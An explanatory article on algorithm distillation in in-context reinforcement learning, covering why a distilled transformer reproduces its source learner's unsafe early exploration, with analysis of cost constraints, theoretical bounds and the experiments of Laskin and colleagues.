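# Algorithm distillation and the unsafe early behaviour of the source learner

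## What is algorithm distillation, and what makes an early episode unsafe?

Algorithm distillation (AD) trains a neural network so that it can later improve at an unfamiliar task by trial and error without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at DeepMind. The training data are complete records of other programs learning, with every attempt in order from the first clumsy ones to the last skilled ones. To predict these records well, the network has to reproduce the improvement they record, and so it can improve at a new task too. It may also reproduce the early behaviour. The earliest attempts in a record usually come from a learner with no knowledge of its task, so some of them cause damage in tasks where mistakes can be harmful.

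### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown the correct ones. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The task is the set of rules that determine the reward and the next state. Researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process, in which both depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, typically a probability for each available action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected return.

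An agent is in a dark room of nine by nine squares. It starts each episode on the centre square and has twenty moves. On each move it can step left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. One square holds a goal worth a reward of 1, and reaching it ends the episode. The agent knows its own coordinates but cannot see the goal, so it discovers the goal only by stepping on it. This setup is close to the Dark Room that Laskin and colleagues used as a test bed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds invisible obstacles in a version called SafeDarkRoom, with 25 of them on the 81 squares in the paper's example. Each step onto an obstacle counts as one unit of harm. Moving the goal and the obstacles makes a new task.

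An untrained learner in the dark room acts almost at random because it has no experience to show which actions are better. It has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not know, before it can exploit what it finds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a release of test environments for safe learning, illustrates the danger with a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm might flail about and hit someone working nearby. In the dark room, if the obstacles are scattered evenly, nearly a third of the squares around the agent hold one. An agent that picks among its five actions at random moves on about sixteen of its twenty turns, so it steps on an obstacle roughly four to five times per episode. It usually finishes without finding the goal.

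Some of the harm in a bad early episode may be unavoidable for any agent that searches, because no agent can deduce the position of an obstacle it can't sense. Even a careful searcher will hit a few obstacles in a new room. The rest of the harm comes from searching badly. A careful searcher remembers each obstacle and walks around it afterwards, while a random one may step on the same square four times.

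### From learning histories to a network with fixed weights

An ordinary reinforcement learner stores what it learns in its weights. Each reward changes them slightly, and a new task requires another long training run. In-context reinforcement learning instead stores this information in a context, the record of past states, actions and rewards on the current task, which the network receives along with the current state. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work from 2016 and credit the AD paper with the name. In their account, the defining sign is that performance improves as the context fills with information about the task. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally describes an agent that draws its action from $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ never change, the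 context $C_0$ is empty, and every step appends one more transition to the context.

Engineers can produce such a network by rewarding it directly for doing well across many tasks. AD trains it by imitation instead. A policy maps a state to an action, and a learning algorithm can be seen as mapping the whole history, across all episodes so far, to the next action. Its internal steps, such as gradient updates and value estimates, are reflected in its behaviour. So if a network can imitate a policy from examples of states and actions, it should be able to imitate a learning algorithm from examples of histories and actions.

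The source algorithm is the learner whose runs the network will imitate. The experimenters draw many tasks from one family, such as dark rooms with the goal in different places. On each task, they run the source algorithm from scratch until it finds an optimal or near-optimal policy. They save every step of every episode in order, and the record of one run on one task is called a learning history. The choice of source is open. Laskin and colleagues used a classical rule for choosing among slot machines and two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods (A3C and DQN).

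Next comes the training of a causal transformer, a network of the kind behind large language models, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. The experimenters cut a stretch out of a randomly chosen learning history, long enough to cover several episodes, and train the transformer to predict every action in it. The stretch can begin anywhere in the run. Over the whole dataset, the training minimises

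$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \,\middle|\, s_t^{(n)},\, h_{t-1}^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ counts the learning histories, $t$ counts the steps within a history, $a_t$ is the action the source actually took, $s_t$ is the state it observed, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that came before. In practice the length of the stretch limits how much of $h_{t-1}$ the transformer receives. Suppose the source stepped left. If the transformer had given "left" a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss; if it had given "left" only 0.2, the step adds about 1.61. Whether stepping left was a good idea makes no difference to either number. Rewards enter as part of the history that the transformer reads, and the loss grades only the match between the predicted action and the recorded one.

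The stretch has to span several episodes because the source's policy hardly changes within one, so a transformer that received only that episode could predict well by copying a fixed policy. Across several episodes the actions improve, and to predict the later ones, a transformer must infer from the earlier ones how skilled the source is at that point and how it will improve next. Laskin and colleagues describe the result as distilling a "policy improvement operator" into the network.

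At deployment the weights are frozen and the context starts empty, without a demonstration. The transformer receives the first state of a task it has not seen before and outputs a probability for each action, and the agent takes one of them. The new transition goes into the context, and the next action depends on it. The context is kept when the episode ends and the environment resets, but once it is full, the oldest transitions drop out. In the dark room, the agent might wander for three episodes, reach the goal in the fourth, and walk straight there in the fifth because the context now contains the record of that reward.

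A simpler alternative, which Laskin and colleagues call Expert Distillation, trains the same network with the same long contexts, but only on data from sources that have already mastered their tasks. In the dark room, these data show agents walking directly to the goal, because each learned long ago where the goal is in its own room. The data therefore contain no examples of searching, but a network trained to imitate these experts must search when it is placed in a room with the goal somewhere new.

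This makes the early episodes awkward to get rid of. They are the worst part of a learning history by any measure of skill, and they are also the part that shows how a learner gets from ignorance to knowledge. Anyone who wants AD without the reckless start has to separate the exploring from the harm in it, or find another source for the exploring. (Decision-pretrained transformers, a related design, learn from optimal actions instead of the source's own.)

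### Poor behaviour and unsafe behaviour

An agent can perform poorly without causing harm. The table shows four ways an agent could spend an episode in the dark room when the user tolerates at most two steps onto obstacles. The numbers are illustrative.

| Behaviour in one episode | Return | Cost | Within a budget of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the centre square for all twenty moves | 0 | 0 | Yes |
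| Wanders, misses the goal, steps on obstacles five times | 0 | 5 | No |
| Walks straight to the goal across three obstacles | 1 | 3 | No |
| Reaches the goal by a longer, clear route | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Cost is a signal separate from reward that counts harm, here 1 for each step onto an obstacle. The budget is the largest total cost the user allows in one episode. The agent that stands still and the agent that blunders about have the same return, so they look the same on a graph of returns. The third agent gets the maximum return but exceeds the budget. A cost signal is therefore needed to show that an early episode is unsafe. The original Dark Room has no obstacles, so a low return there means only that the agent has not found the goal.

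Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each obstacle does not express a limit such as "no more than two". Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and the only route crosses three obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1 per obstacle, the trip scores 0.7, and an agent that maximises the score will make it. With a penalty of 0.5, the trip scores −0.5, and the agent does better by never moving. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue on these grounds in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before running the learner. They add that a fixed penalty does not guarantee safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

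Their preferred framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in the 1990s and which has become the usual one in research on safe reinforcement learning. It keeps the two signals apart. Write $G(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$, $G_c(\tau)$ for its total cost, and $\delta$ for the budget. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G(\tau)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_c(\tau)\right] \le \delta .$$

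The agent should earn as much reward as it can among the policies whose expected cost stays within the budget. Standing still in the dark room satisfies the constraint, but the maximisation rules it out whenever another policy within the budget earns more.

When an agent learns while deployed, it also matters which episodes the constraint covers. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by Moeini and colleagues, maximises the sum of expected returns over all $K$ test episodes and requires $\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta$ for every $k$ separately, so the first episode has the same budget as the last. A constraint on the average would be much weaker. With a budget of 2, an agent that incurs a cost of 11 in its first episode and 1 in each of the next nine would satisfy it, because the average is exactly 2, even though the first episode exceeded the budget by 9.

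Even the per-episode constraint limits only expected cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Suppose an agent's first episode has zero cost in nine rooms out of ten, but in the tenth the agent moves back and forth between two neighbouring obstacles for all twenty moves. Its expected cost is 2, which is within budget. Two other measures reveal the problem. The violation rate, which is the share of episodes that exceed the budget, is 10 per cent. The excess cost, which is the mean amount over budget with compliant episodes counted as zero, is 1.8. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints that address the same weakness, including a cap on the probability of exceeding a cost limit and a cap on the average cost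 of the worst outcomes. None of these measures can detect a hazard that the designer left out of the cost function.

The source algorithm can make its mistakes in a simulator, where collisions cause no physical damage, but the AD model makes them wherever someone deploys it. In standard reinforcement learning, training ends before deployment, so a user can judge the finished policy first. An AD model adapts during deployment, which is why Moeini and colleagues want the constraint to hold throughout adaptation as well as at the end. The early phase also recurs with each new task, because the model starts with an empty context and unchanged weights. A thousand robots in different unfamiliar buildings would each go through a first episode, and collisions in one building wouldn't help prevent collisions in another.

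## Why does a distilled model repeat the reckless start of its source?

The distilled model repeats the source's reckless start because of its training loss. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce the source's early behaviour exactly, including the harm. This applies to any source that begins each task with no information about it.

### The best possible predictor

Take one particular history $h$ and current state $s$, and let $p(a \mid h,s)$ be the probability that the source picks action $a$ in that situation. The model's average loss there is

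$$-\sum_a p(a\mid h,s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid h,s),$$

which is smallest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $p$ for every action. Suppose that at some point in its first episode the source moves left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent. A model with the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that puts 95 per cent on left has an average loss of 0.93, because it does very badly on the records in which the source moved right. If there is an obstacle on the right, a model that avoids it more often than the source did therefore scores worse.

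The second step goes from single actions to whole runs. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, a theoretical study of in-context reinforcement learning, write the probability of a complete record $D_T$ of $T$ steps on task $M$ as a product:

$$P_M(D_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P_M(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)\;P_M(r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The task alone determines the first factor (the next state) and the third (the reward). Only the middle factor depends on who is acting. Before the first move, model and source both have an empty history, so they have the same distribution over first moves. The task turns these into the same distribution over second states, and the argument repeats until the end of the run. If the two agree on the middle factor after every history, they agree on the whole product. For every episode $k$, then,

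$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right].$$

The distilled model would also match its source's return, violation rate and excess cost, even if nobody recorded any costs. For example, a model trained on obstacle rooms, with rewards but no costs in the record, would visit each square as often as a source that learned from rewards alone, so it would step on as many obstacles.

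The equality is between averages over many runs, and it requires the history to contain everything the source has learned about the task. The history omits an ordinary learner's random initial weights, but this doesn't break the equality, because the experimenters draw the weights independently of the task. The probabilities $p$ average over these weights, and for a given history that average is the same on every task.

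Training on thousands of tasks does not make a distilled transformer safer at the start of a new one. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the distilled model as inferring the task from the history and then acting as the source would on that task. On the first move, there is no history to infer from. Even if the model could identify the task at once, it would be no safer, because it would still act as the source does, and the source blunders at that stage on every task.

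### An even chance in the first episode

Suppose the source hits a hazard at most once per episode, and in episode $k$ it does so with probability $0.5 \times 0.99^{k-1}$. The chance is one half in the first episode. It halves roughly every 69 episodes and is down to about 1 in 46,000 by episode 1,000. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of hits in the run:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{1000} 0.5 \times 0.99^{k-1} = 0.5 \times \frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{0.01} \approx 50.$$

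About 32 of the 50 fall in the first hundred episodes.

A perfectly distilled model repeats its source's curve on every new task. It hits a hazard in only 5 per cent of episodes over the whole run, but a user who needs it for just ten episodes gets nearly five hits. If a thousand robots used the model in unfamiliar buildings, about 500 would hit something in their first episode.

Training the source for longer doesn't make the distilled model's first episode safer. Doubling the runs to 2,000 episodes halves the average rate of unsafe behaviour to 2.5 per cent, but the chance of it in the first episode is still one half. Adding more histories of the same kind doesn't help either, because a model that fits them better reproduces that chance more closely.

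### How closely a trained transformer tracks its source

No real transformer is a perfect predictor, so a distilled model can drift from its source. Lin, Bai and Mei prove a limit on how far. They distinguish the algorithm that gathers the records from the one that supplies the actions to imitate, and AD is the case where the two are the same.

They assume that the $n$ training records are independent runs, each on a task drawn at random from one distribution, and they measure performance on tasks from that same distribution. They also assume that some setting of the network's weights comes close to the source's action probabilities, with $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ bounding the remaining gap, and that training finds the weights that minimise the loss. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

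$$\left|R_{\text{model}}(T)-R_{\text{source}}(T)\right| \le c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

$R(T)$ is the expected total reward over the $T$ steps of a run, and $c$ is a fixed constant. $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of noticeably different algorithms that the network could represent, so a more flexible network needs more data.

The proof first shows that the model's action probabilities are close to the source's, on average, over the histories that the source itself produces. It then replaces the source with the model one step at a time. If the source chooses the first 100 actions in one run and the first 101 in another, and the model chooses the rest, the runs differ only in who chooses action 101. Their expected total rewards therefore differ by at most the gap in action probabilities at that step multiplied by the largest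 possible total. Adding up these differences over all the steps gives the bound. One factor of $T$ comes from this sum and the other from the largest possible total.

Lin and colleagues state the result for reward, but the replacement argument in their proof covers any bounded quantity computable from the record. If the record contains costs, the cost of the first episode is such a quantity, so the model's first-episode cost must also approach the source's. The bound applies in both directions, so a well-fitted model can be neither much worse nor much better than its source. Lin and colleagues conclude that when the recorded algorithm performs poorly, no number of records can be expected to yield a good model.

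The bound is numerically weak. A run of 1,000 episodes with 20 moves each has $T = 20{,}000$, so $T^2$ is 400 million. If each reward is 0 or 1, two agents can never differ by more than 20,000 in total reward, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below that. Even with the constant and the logarithm both set to 1 and a network that could match the source exactly, this takes more than 400 million records. Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 for their dark rooms. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a tighter kind of result for deterministic experts, which always choose the same action in the same situation. The squared distance between the two distributions over whole runs is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and the length of the run does not appear as a factor. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) that Laskin and colleagues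 distilled for slot machines is deterministic apart from ties, but A3C picks its actions at random from a distribution.

In experiments, transformers match their sources far more closely than the bound requires. Lin and colleagues trained a small transformer on 100,000 records of LinUCB, a version of UCB, choosing among ten noisy options for 200 rounds. The transformer closely matched LinUCB in how much reward it lost over time by not picking the best option. In a simpler problem with five options, the curves of lost reward for the transformer and its source overlapped completely.

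The first of these experiments also included a simpler rule, which tries every option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. This rule lost less reward than LinUCB in the early rounds, but the transformer still followed LinUCB. LinUCB's extra exploration helped later, when the simpler rule kept losing reward because it had sometimes settled on the wrong option. A poor start can therefore come partly from exploration that improves later results. These problems have no hazards, so the experiments show that a transformer inherits early losses of reward but don't measure whether it inherits unsafe behaviour.

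### What breaks the equality

The derivation assumes that the model sees the full history from the first step, but the training stretches can begin anywhere in a run. At the start of each stretch, the transformer predicts an action from an empty context, whether the source was in its first episode or its last. Its best prediction is therefore an average of the source's behaviour over the whole run. At deployment, the model's first moves should resemble that average, and they may look more purposeful than the source's first moves did.

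Copying the source's late behaviour need not be any safer. Late in a run, the source walks confidently around obstacles it has located in its own room, but a model that copies this behaviour in a new room has no information about where the obstacles are. A limited context also causes forgetting. Once the record of an early collision drops out of the context, the only remaining evidence of the obstacle is the detours the model has made since.

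Information missing from the record is a subtler problem. For the dark rooms, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with 100 actors, copies of the agent that explore the same task in parallel and pool what they learn, and saved each actor's history separately. One actor may start to avoid an obstacle that another actor hit, with nothing in its own history to explain the change. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this kind of gap. When a hidden factor influences the recorded actions, a model that predicts actions from the past can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task. In a new room it might turn left by chance and then carry on as though it had a reason to. The mistake does not arise when no hidden factor influences the actions, as in the complete record of a single learner. A source that reacts to costs missing from the record creates the same gap.

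Pooling also makes each actor's own record improve in fewer steps than the source as a whole. Laskin and colleagues give this as the reason their model needed fewer steps than A3C to learn a task. The speed-up is consistent with the derivation, because the model imitates the history of one actor, which reflects the discoveries of a hundred actors but includes only that actor's steps.

Training choices also affect what the model imitates. If the engineers skip episodes when they prepare the data, the model learns to match the remaining episodes rather than the source's full history. On the harder version of the dark room, Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing, which treats every recorded action as slightly uncertain. The standard form of the technique, with their setting of 0.2 and five possible actions, gives the recorded action a target probability of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04.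 A model that fits those targets perfectly acts at random a fifth of the time, even at the end of a run, when the source has stopped making mistakes. The added randomness hardly matters in a first episode that is random anyway, but it can cause more collisions later.

The distilled model also has ordinary fitting error, and average loss is a poor measure of that error in the early episodes, which matter most here. If all episodes are equally long, the first ten of a thousand make up only 1 per cent of the recorded steps, so a model could predict them badly and still have a very low average loss.

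Other departures come from how people use the finished model. The theorem covers only tasks from the training distribution, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar ones. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their transformers did not generalise well to shifted rewards or longer runs. Laskin and colleagues got better results with slot machines. They trained a model on problems where the odd-numbered arms usually paid out, and it performed nearly as well as UCB on problems where the even-numbered arms usually paid out instead.

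How the agent picks an action from the model's probabilities also matters. Laskin and colleagues sample, which keeps the source's randomness. Suppose an engineer instead has the agent always take the most probable action, and the model's opening distribution gives "stay" 24 per cent and each of the four moves 19 per cent. The agent then stands still, incurs no penalty and earns no return. If "left" has the 24 per cent instead, the agent walks left and hits whatever is there. The five-percentage-point difference that decides between these outcomes might be only noise from training.

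In Safe AD, Moeini and colleagues record the cost of each step as well as the reward, and they give the model two extra inputs, a target return-to-go and a target cost-to-go. The model then predicts what the source did in the records that matched those targets, so a request for an unusually low cost selects only part of the source's behaviour. Of these departures, only the cost target is intended for safety.

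### How much of the early harm is avoidable

The equality shows that a model inherits the harm, but not how much of it another method could remove. That amount depends on the kind of harm.

Some hazards are common to all tasks. Suppose every room in the family had a pit in the same corner. Thousands of training histories would show agents falling into it, and the transformer could easily store its position in its weights. Even so, the AD loss would not train the model to avoid the pit in a first episode. Each source agent started from scratch and fell in at the usual rate, so the model that best predicts those early actions would fall in too. This is the most wasteful part of the inherited harm, because the training data already contain the information needed to avoid it. For the model to use that information from its first move, engineers have to change the actions it imitates or the objective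 it optimises.

Other harm comes from repeating a mistake after its result is known. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trace this to the way most sources learn. A gradient-based learner changes its policy in small steps, and some algorithms deliberately prevent abrupt changes because these can destabilise learning. The source may therefore need many updates to learn from one discovery, and it keeps choosing poor actions in the meantime. For example, if each update can cut the probability of a harmful move by at most a fifth, getting it from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent takes 14 updates. A transformer doesn't have this limitation, because the first collision is in its context as soon as it happens, but it still reacts late because it imitates histories in which the source did.

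In the earlier example, this part could account for 49 of the 50 expected hits. If all 50 involve one hazard that never moves and is easy to walk around, a learner that remembered its first collision would not repeat it.

The diagnosis is plausible, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that imitating complete histories can pass on the source's suboptimal behaviour. But the main experiments of Son and colleagues do not vary the speed of the updates alone, and they measure return and success, not cost. Son and colleagues did compare two source algorithms on simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained the In-context Decision Transformer, a relative of AD, on histories from PPO and then on histories from SAC, both standard reinforcement-learning methods. With PPO as the source, it succeeded 95 per cent of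 the time at picking up and placing an object and 96 per cent at sweeping. With SAC, the figures were 17 and 4 per cent.

The choice of source algorithm clearly matters a great deal. PPO produced a better model than SAC, even though Son and colleagues cite PPO as one of the algorithms that deliberately limit abrupt changes. They had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence against their diagnosis. But it suggests that the speed of updates is only one of the things a model inherits from its source.

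The remaining harm comes from discovering hazards that are specific to the new task, and no method can avoid it without prior information. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one has a hidden obstacle on the left and the other has one on the right. An agent that has to walk through, and that goes left with probability $q$, hits the obstacle with probability $q$ in the first corridor and $1-q$ in the second. The average over the two corridors is one half for any $q$, so a more sophisticated method doesn't help. The agent can do better only if it has a sensor or a map, knows that obstacles are more common on one side, or is allowed to stay where it is and earn nothing.

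In the dark room with 25 obstacles, an agent entering a new square has about a 0.31 chance of hitting an obstacle, whichever new square it picks. A random walk of sixteen moves on an open grid enters about ten new squares, so it hits roughly three obstacles for the first time. The random agent hit obstacles four to five times per episode in this room, so only one or two of those hits were repeats. Repeat hits build up over later episodes, as the agent returns to squares it has already found to be dangerous.

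*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, cites research that explicitly treats early actions as a way to gather information as well as earn reward. A careful agent can control how much it explores at once. With a budget of 2 per episode and an average cost of 0.31 per new square, it can visit about six new squares in an episode and use its other moves on squares it knows are clear. Searching the whole room at that rate takes about thirteen episodes. The agent hits as many obstacles in total as one that rushes through every square once, but its expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first.

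## Does the model replay a schedule or respond to what it has seen?

A distilled model can improve over episodes in two ways. It can infer from its context how far a run appears to have progressed and imitate the source learner at that stage, or it can use the rewards and costs in its context to choose actions for the particular task. The difference matters for safety because a model that matches stages will act recklessly whenever its context resembles the source learner's early episodes, even if that context shows where the hazards are.

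### Contexts that would separate the two

The transformer receives no episode number, so it has to infer two things from the context $c$: the stage $k$ that the source had reached, and the task $g$ it was working on. The best possible prediction averages over both,

$$\pi(a\mid c,s)=\sum_{k,g}P(k,g\mid c,s)\;p(a\mid c,s,k,g),$$

where $P(k,g\mid c,s)$ is the probability of that stage and task given the context and current state, and $p$ is the source's probability of choosing action $a$ there. A perfect predictor would therefore match stages and use evidence about the task at the same time. A real network may do much more of one than the other.

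Suppose a tenth of the training stretches come from the early part of a run, and that nine in ten early episodes end without a reward, compared with one in ten later episodes. One unrewarded episode in the context then makes the early stage 50 per cent likely, two make it 90 per cent, and three about 99 per cent. On ordinary tasks that inference is sound. In a much larger room, though, even a skilled agent might need fifty episodes to find the goal, and a model that infers a stage and imitates it would act like a beginner for all fifty. Its own aimless moves would also enter the context and make the early stage seem even more likely. A model that responds to evidence would use whichever of those episodes were still in its context to rule out squares and avoid obstacles it had hit.

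The two kinds of model would also behave differently when the context already holds careful episodes from a different room. A model that matches stages would keep acting as the source learner did late in training, with little exploration, and would walk into obstacles that the context doesn't show. A model that responds to evidence would start searching once the recorded route failed to produce a reward. If the careful episodes come from the same room, both should do well, because the episodes show skilled behaviour and where the goal is.

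### The tests in the AD paper

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot identify from its first observation, so that it has to learn by trial and error. They trained five models for each environment and ran each model on 20 test tasks. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze, a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images. The table compares AD with expert distillation, the variant trained only on skilled behaviour.

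| Environment | What the agent must find | Source | AD | Expert distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten slot machines, 100 pulls | The machines that pay | UCB | Learns, even with the pattern reversed | Poor, though above chance on the familiar pattern |
| Dark Room, 9 × 9 | A goal square | A3C | Learns | Flat or worsening |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17 × 17 | A goal square that pays only once | A3C | Learns | Flat or worsening |
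| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 | An invisible key, then an invisible door | A3C | Near-optimal | Slight improvement |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform | DQN | Learns | Flat or worsening |

RL², an earlier method that trains a network directly to earn reward over several episodes of a new task, served as a rough upper limit. After a billion steps of training, RL² did no better than AD in the dark rooms. In Watermaze, AD came within 13 per cent of RL².

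AD was near-optimal on Key-to-Door tasks that were mostly unseen in training, so it was not recalling answers from training. Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. AD did need a variety of training tasks, since models trained on 18 or fewer showed no improvement on new ones. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks showed a little improvement, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or more.

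Expert distillation mostly failed, as you would expect when its training data has no examples of searching. Laskin and colleagues attribute its slight progress in Key-to-Door to the random starting squares, which sometimes put the agent near the key. The comparison shows that a long context is not enough if the training data doesn't show an agent learning. It does not distinguish between the two explanations of AD's success, because expert records contain neither a schedule of improvement nor examples of an agent changing course when rewards don't arrive.

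The experiment with reversed slot machines is better evidence. Late in a training run, the source usually pulled an odd-numbered machine, so a model that only replayed that stage would have kept pulling odd ones after the reversal. AD switched to the even ones, while RL² and expert distillation did not adapt. At least in this simple setting, AD's choices depended on the rewards in its context.

Laskin and colleagues also varied the length of the context. Learning began to appear when the context was about one episode long, because a context of that length still holds most of the previous episode at the start of a new one. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. (The test environment was Dark Room according to the paper's text, but Key-to-Door according to the graph's caption.) The context may not have to hold the recent past in full. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement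 Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* compresses older history into a small fixed memory and matches standard AD's final performance with much shorter contexts.

A model whose context window holds only two to four episodes can't keep count across a thousand episodes. If it follows a schedule, it has to infer its position from how the last few episodes went.

One result suggests that AD learns the pace of improvement in its data. The experimenters ran a single A3C agent on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes and kept every tenth episode. A model trained on these thinned-out records learned much faster than A3C had. The model may have learned how much better the next episode should look, or it may have learned to react more strongly to each reward, since the source's behaviour changes more between episodes in the thinned-out records.

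### Filling the context before the first episode

One way to avoid the poor start is to give the model a context that already contains better episodes. Laskin and colleagues tested this in Dark Room. Before the model acted, they filled its context with episodes from different points in the source algorithm's training on held-out tasks, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation improved slightly on the policy it was given, then stopped improving. AD kept improving until it was near-optimal, whichever policy it was given, and got there faster when the episodes were better.

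So a user can skip the poor start if someone has good episodes from the same task. In this experiment, those episodes existed because the source algorithm had already trained on that task and made its early mistakes there. The reckless phase still happens, but it happens earlier and, if the task has a simulator, where collisions do no damage. A person steering a robot around a building once might supply a suitable record without any reckless phase, though the experiment used no human demonstrations. The method does not help a robot entering a building that nobody has recorded.

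The result fits a model that matches stages, because such a model would pick up where the loaded episodes left off and continue to improve. It fits a model that responds to evidence equally well, because nearly expert episodes reveal the goal. Loading the same episodes with the rewards deleted, or episodes from another room, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment also measured return but not cost, and the room had no obstacles. If the loaded episodes came from an agent that walks straight across obstacles to the goal, a model that copied them would get a high return from its first episode and could exceed its budget in every episode.

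### Is it an algorithm or a rule of thumb?

In the LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, Sam Marks argued that the experiments do not show a model learning a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Dark Room has 81 tasks that differ only in the position of the goal. Once the context contains an episode that ended in a reward, the model can infer the goal from the agent's final position. The model therefore needs only a short rule: go to where the last rewarded episode ended, or wander if there isn't one. Marks suspected that the models had learned roughly this rule, along with a tendency to act less competently the more their context resembled an untrained agent's.

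His account also covers expert distillation. Every episode in the experts' records ends with a reward, so the network never learns what to do without one. He guessed that it picks a goal familiar from training and walks there repeatedly. He said he would consider it strong evidence of a fairly general algorithm if a model trained on Dark Room could learn a quite different task in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

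One less dismissive commenter thought that the rule of thumb might explain the results but that some algorithm distillation could also be happening. Another pointed out that Watermaze is a fairly large environment where the agent has to navigate from images. Marks replied that, judging by the paper's graphs, the context there probably held only one or two episodes. He argued more generally that a short context is hopeless in large environments with an element of chance, where an agent has to gather statistics over many attempts.

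A third question in the thread is why a model trained on entire runs is so bad at imitating the bad parts. The commenter suggested that copying the last successful episode might be such an easy habit that it displaces other behaviour, or that a sampling setting might favour the likeliest actions. A3C's parallel actors pool their discoveries, which could explain the model's fast improvement without either of these.

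Marks is right that the tests cannot distinguish a general algorithm from a short rule. Even the reversed slot machines only require the model to stay with whichever machine rewards it. But his rule still responds to evidence, since it sends the agent to a different square in each room. In his account, the search before the first reward, when the model imitates an incompetent learner, is the part that resembles a replayed schedule. If he is right about both parts, the model still starts unsafely, because a rule for returning to a reward doesn't keep the agent off obstacles while it looks for one.

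### Changing the order and quality of the histories

A later study varied the training records. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) recorded Q-learning, a simple learner, in several sizes of Dark Room and Key-to-Door and split its histories into early, middle and late thirds. They trained AD on each third, and also trained the same transformer to maximise reward instead of predicting the recorded actions. They scored each model by its average return over 100 test episodes, as a fraction of an expert's return.

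When trained on the early third of each record, AD never scored above 0.4, while the reward-trained versions did much better with the same records and network. The records therefore held enough information to support better behaviour, but AD did not produce it because the source had not yet done so at that stage. This result is expected from the training objective, and it supports the view that AD replays a schedule. When trained on the late thirds, AD was competitive if the data covered many goals. This is surprising because expert distillation failed badly, but the late records were near-optimal rather than perfect, so they may still have contained enough failures to learn from.

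Tarasov and colleagues also shuffled the episodes within each history, which destroys the order of improvement but leaves the evidence in each episode intact. On average, AD did worse than the reward-trained versions on the shuffled data. But it had already done worse on ordered data, so the gap alone does not show how much AD depends on order.

Their hardest test came closest to the case where a task is so difficult that the context still looks like an early one. It used XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with varied rules, and kept only the first third of each history. AD scored 0.22 over 150 test episodes and earned a mean return of 0.21 in the last of them, which suggests that it hardly improved. The best reward-trained version was just as flat, at 0.46 and 0.45, so a flat curve may only mean that a model learned what it could within a few episodes. Earlier work got about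 0.4 from AD with a hundred times as much data and more than three times as many test episodes, so AD's low score here may also reflect a lack of data.

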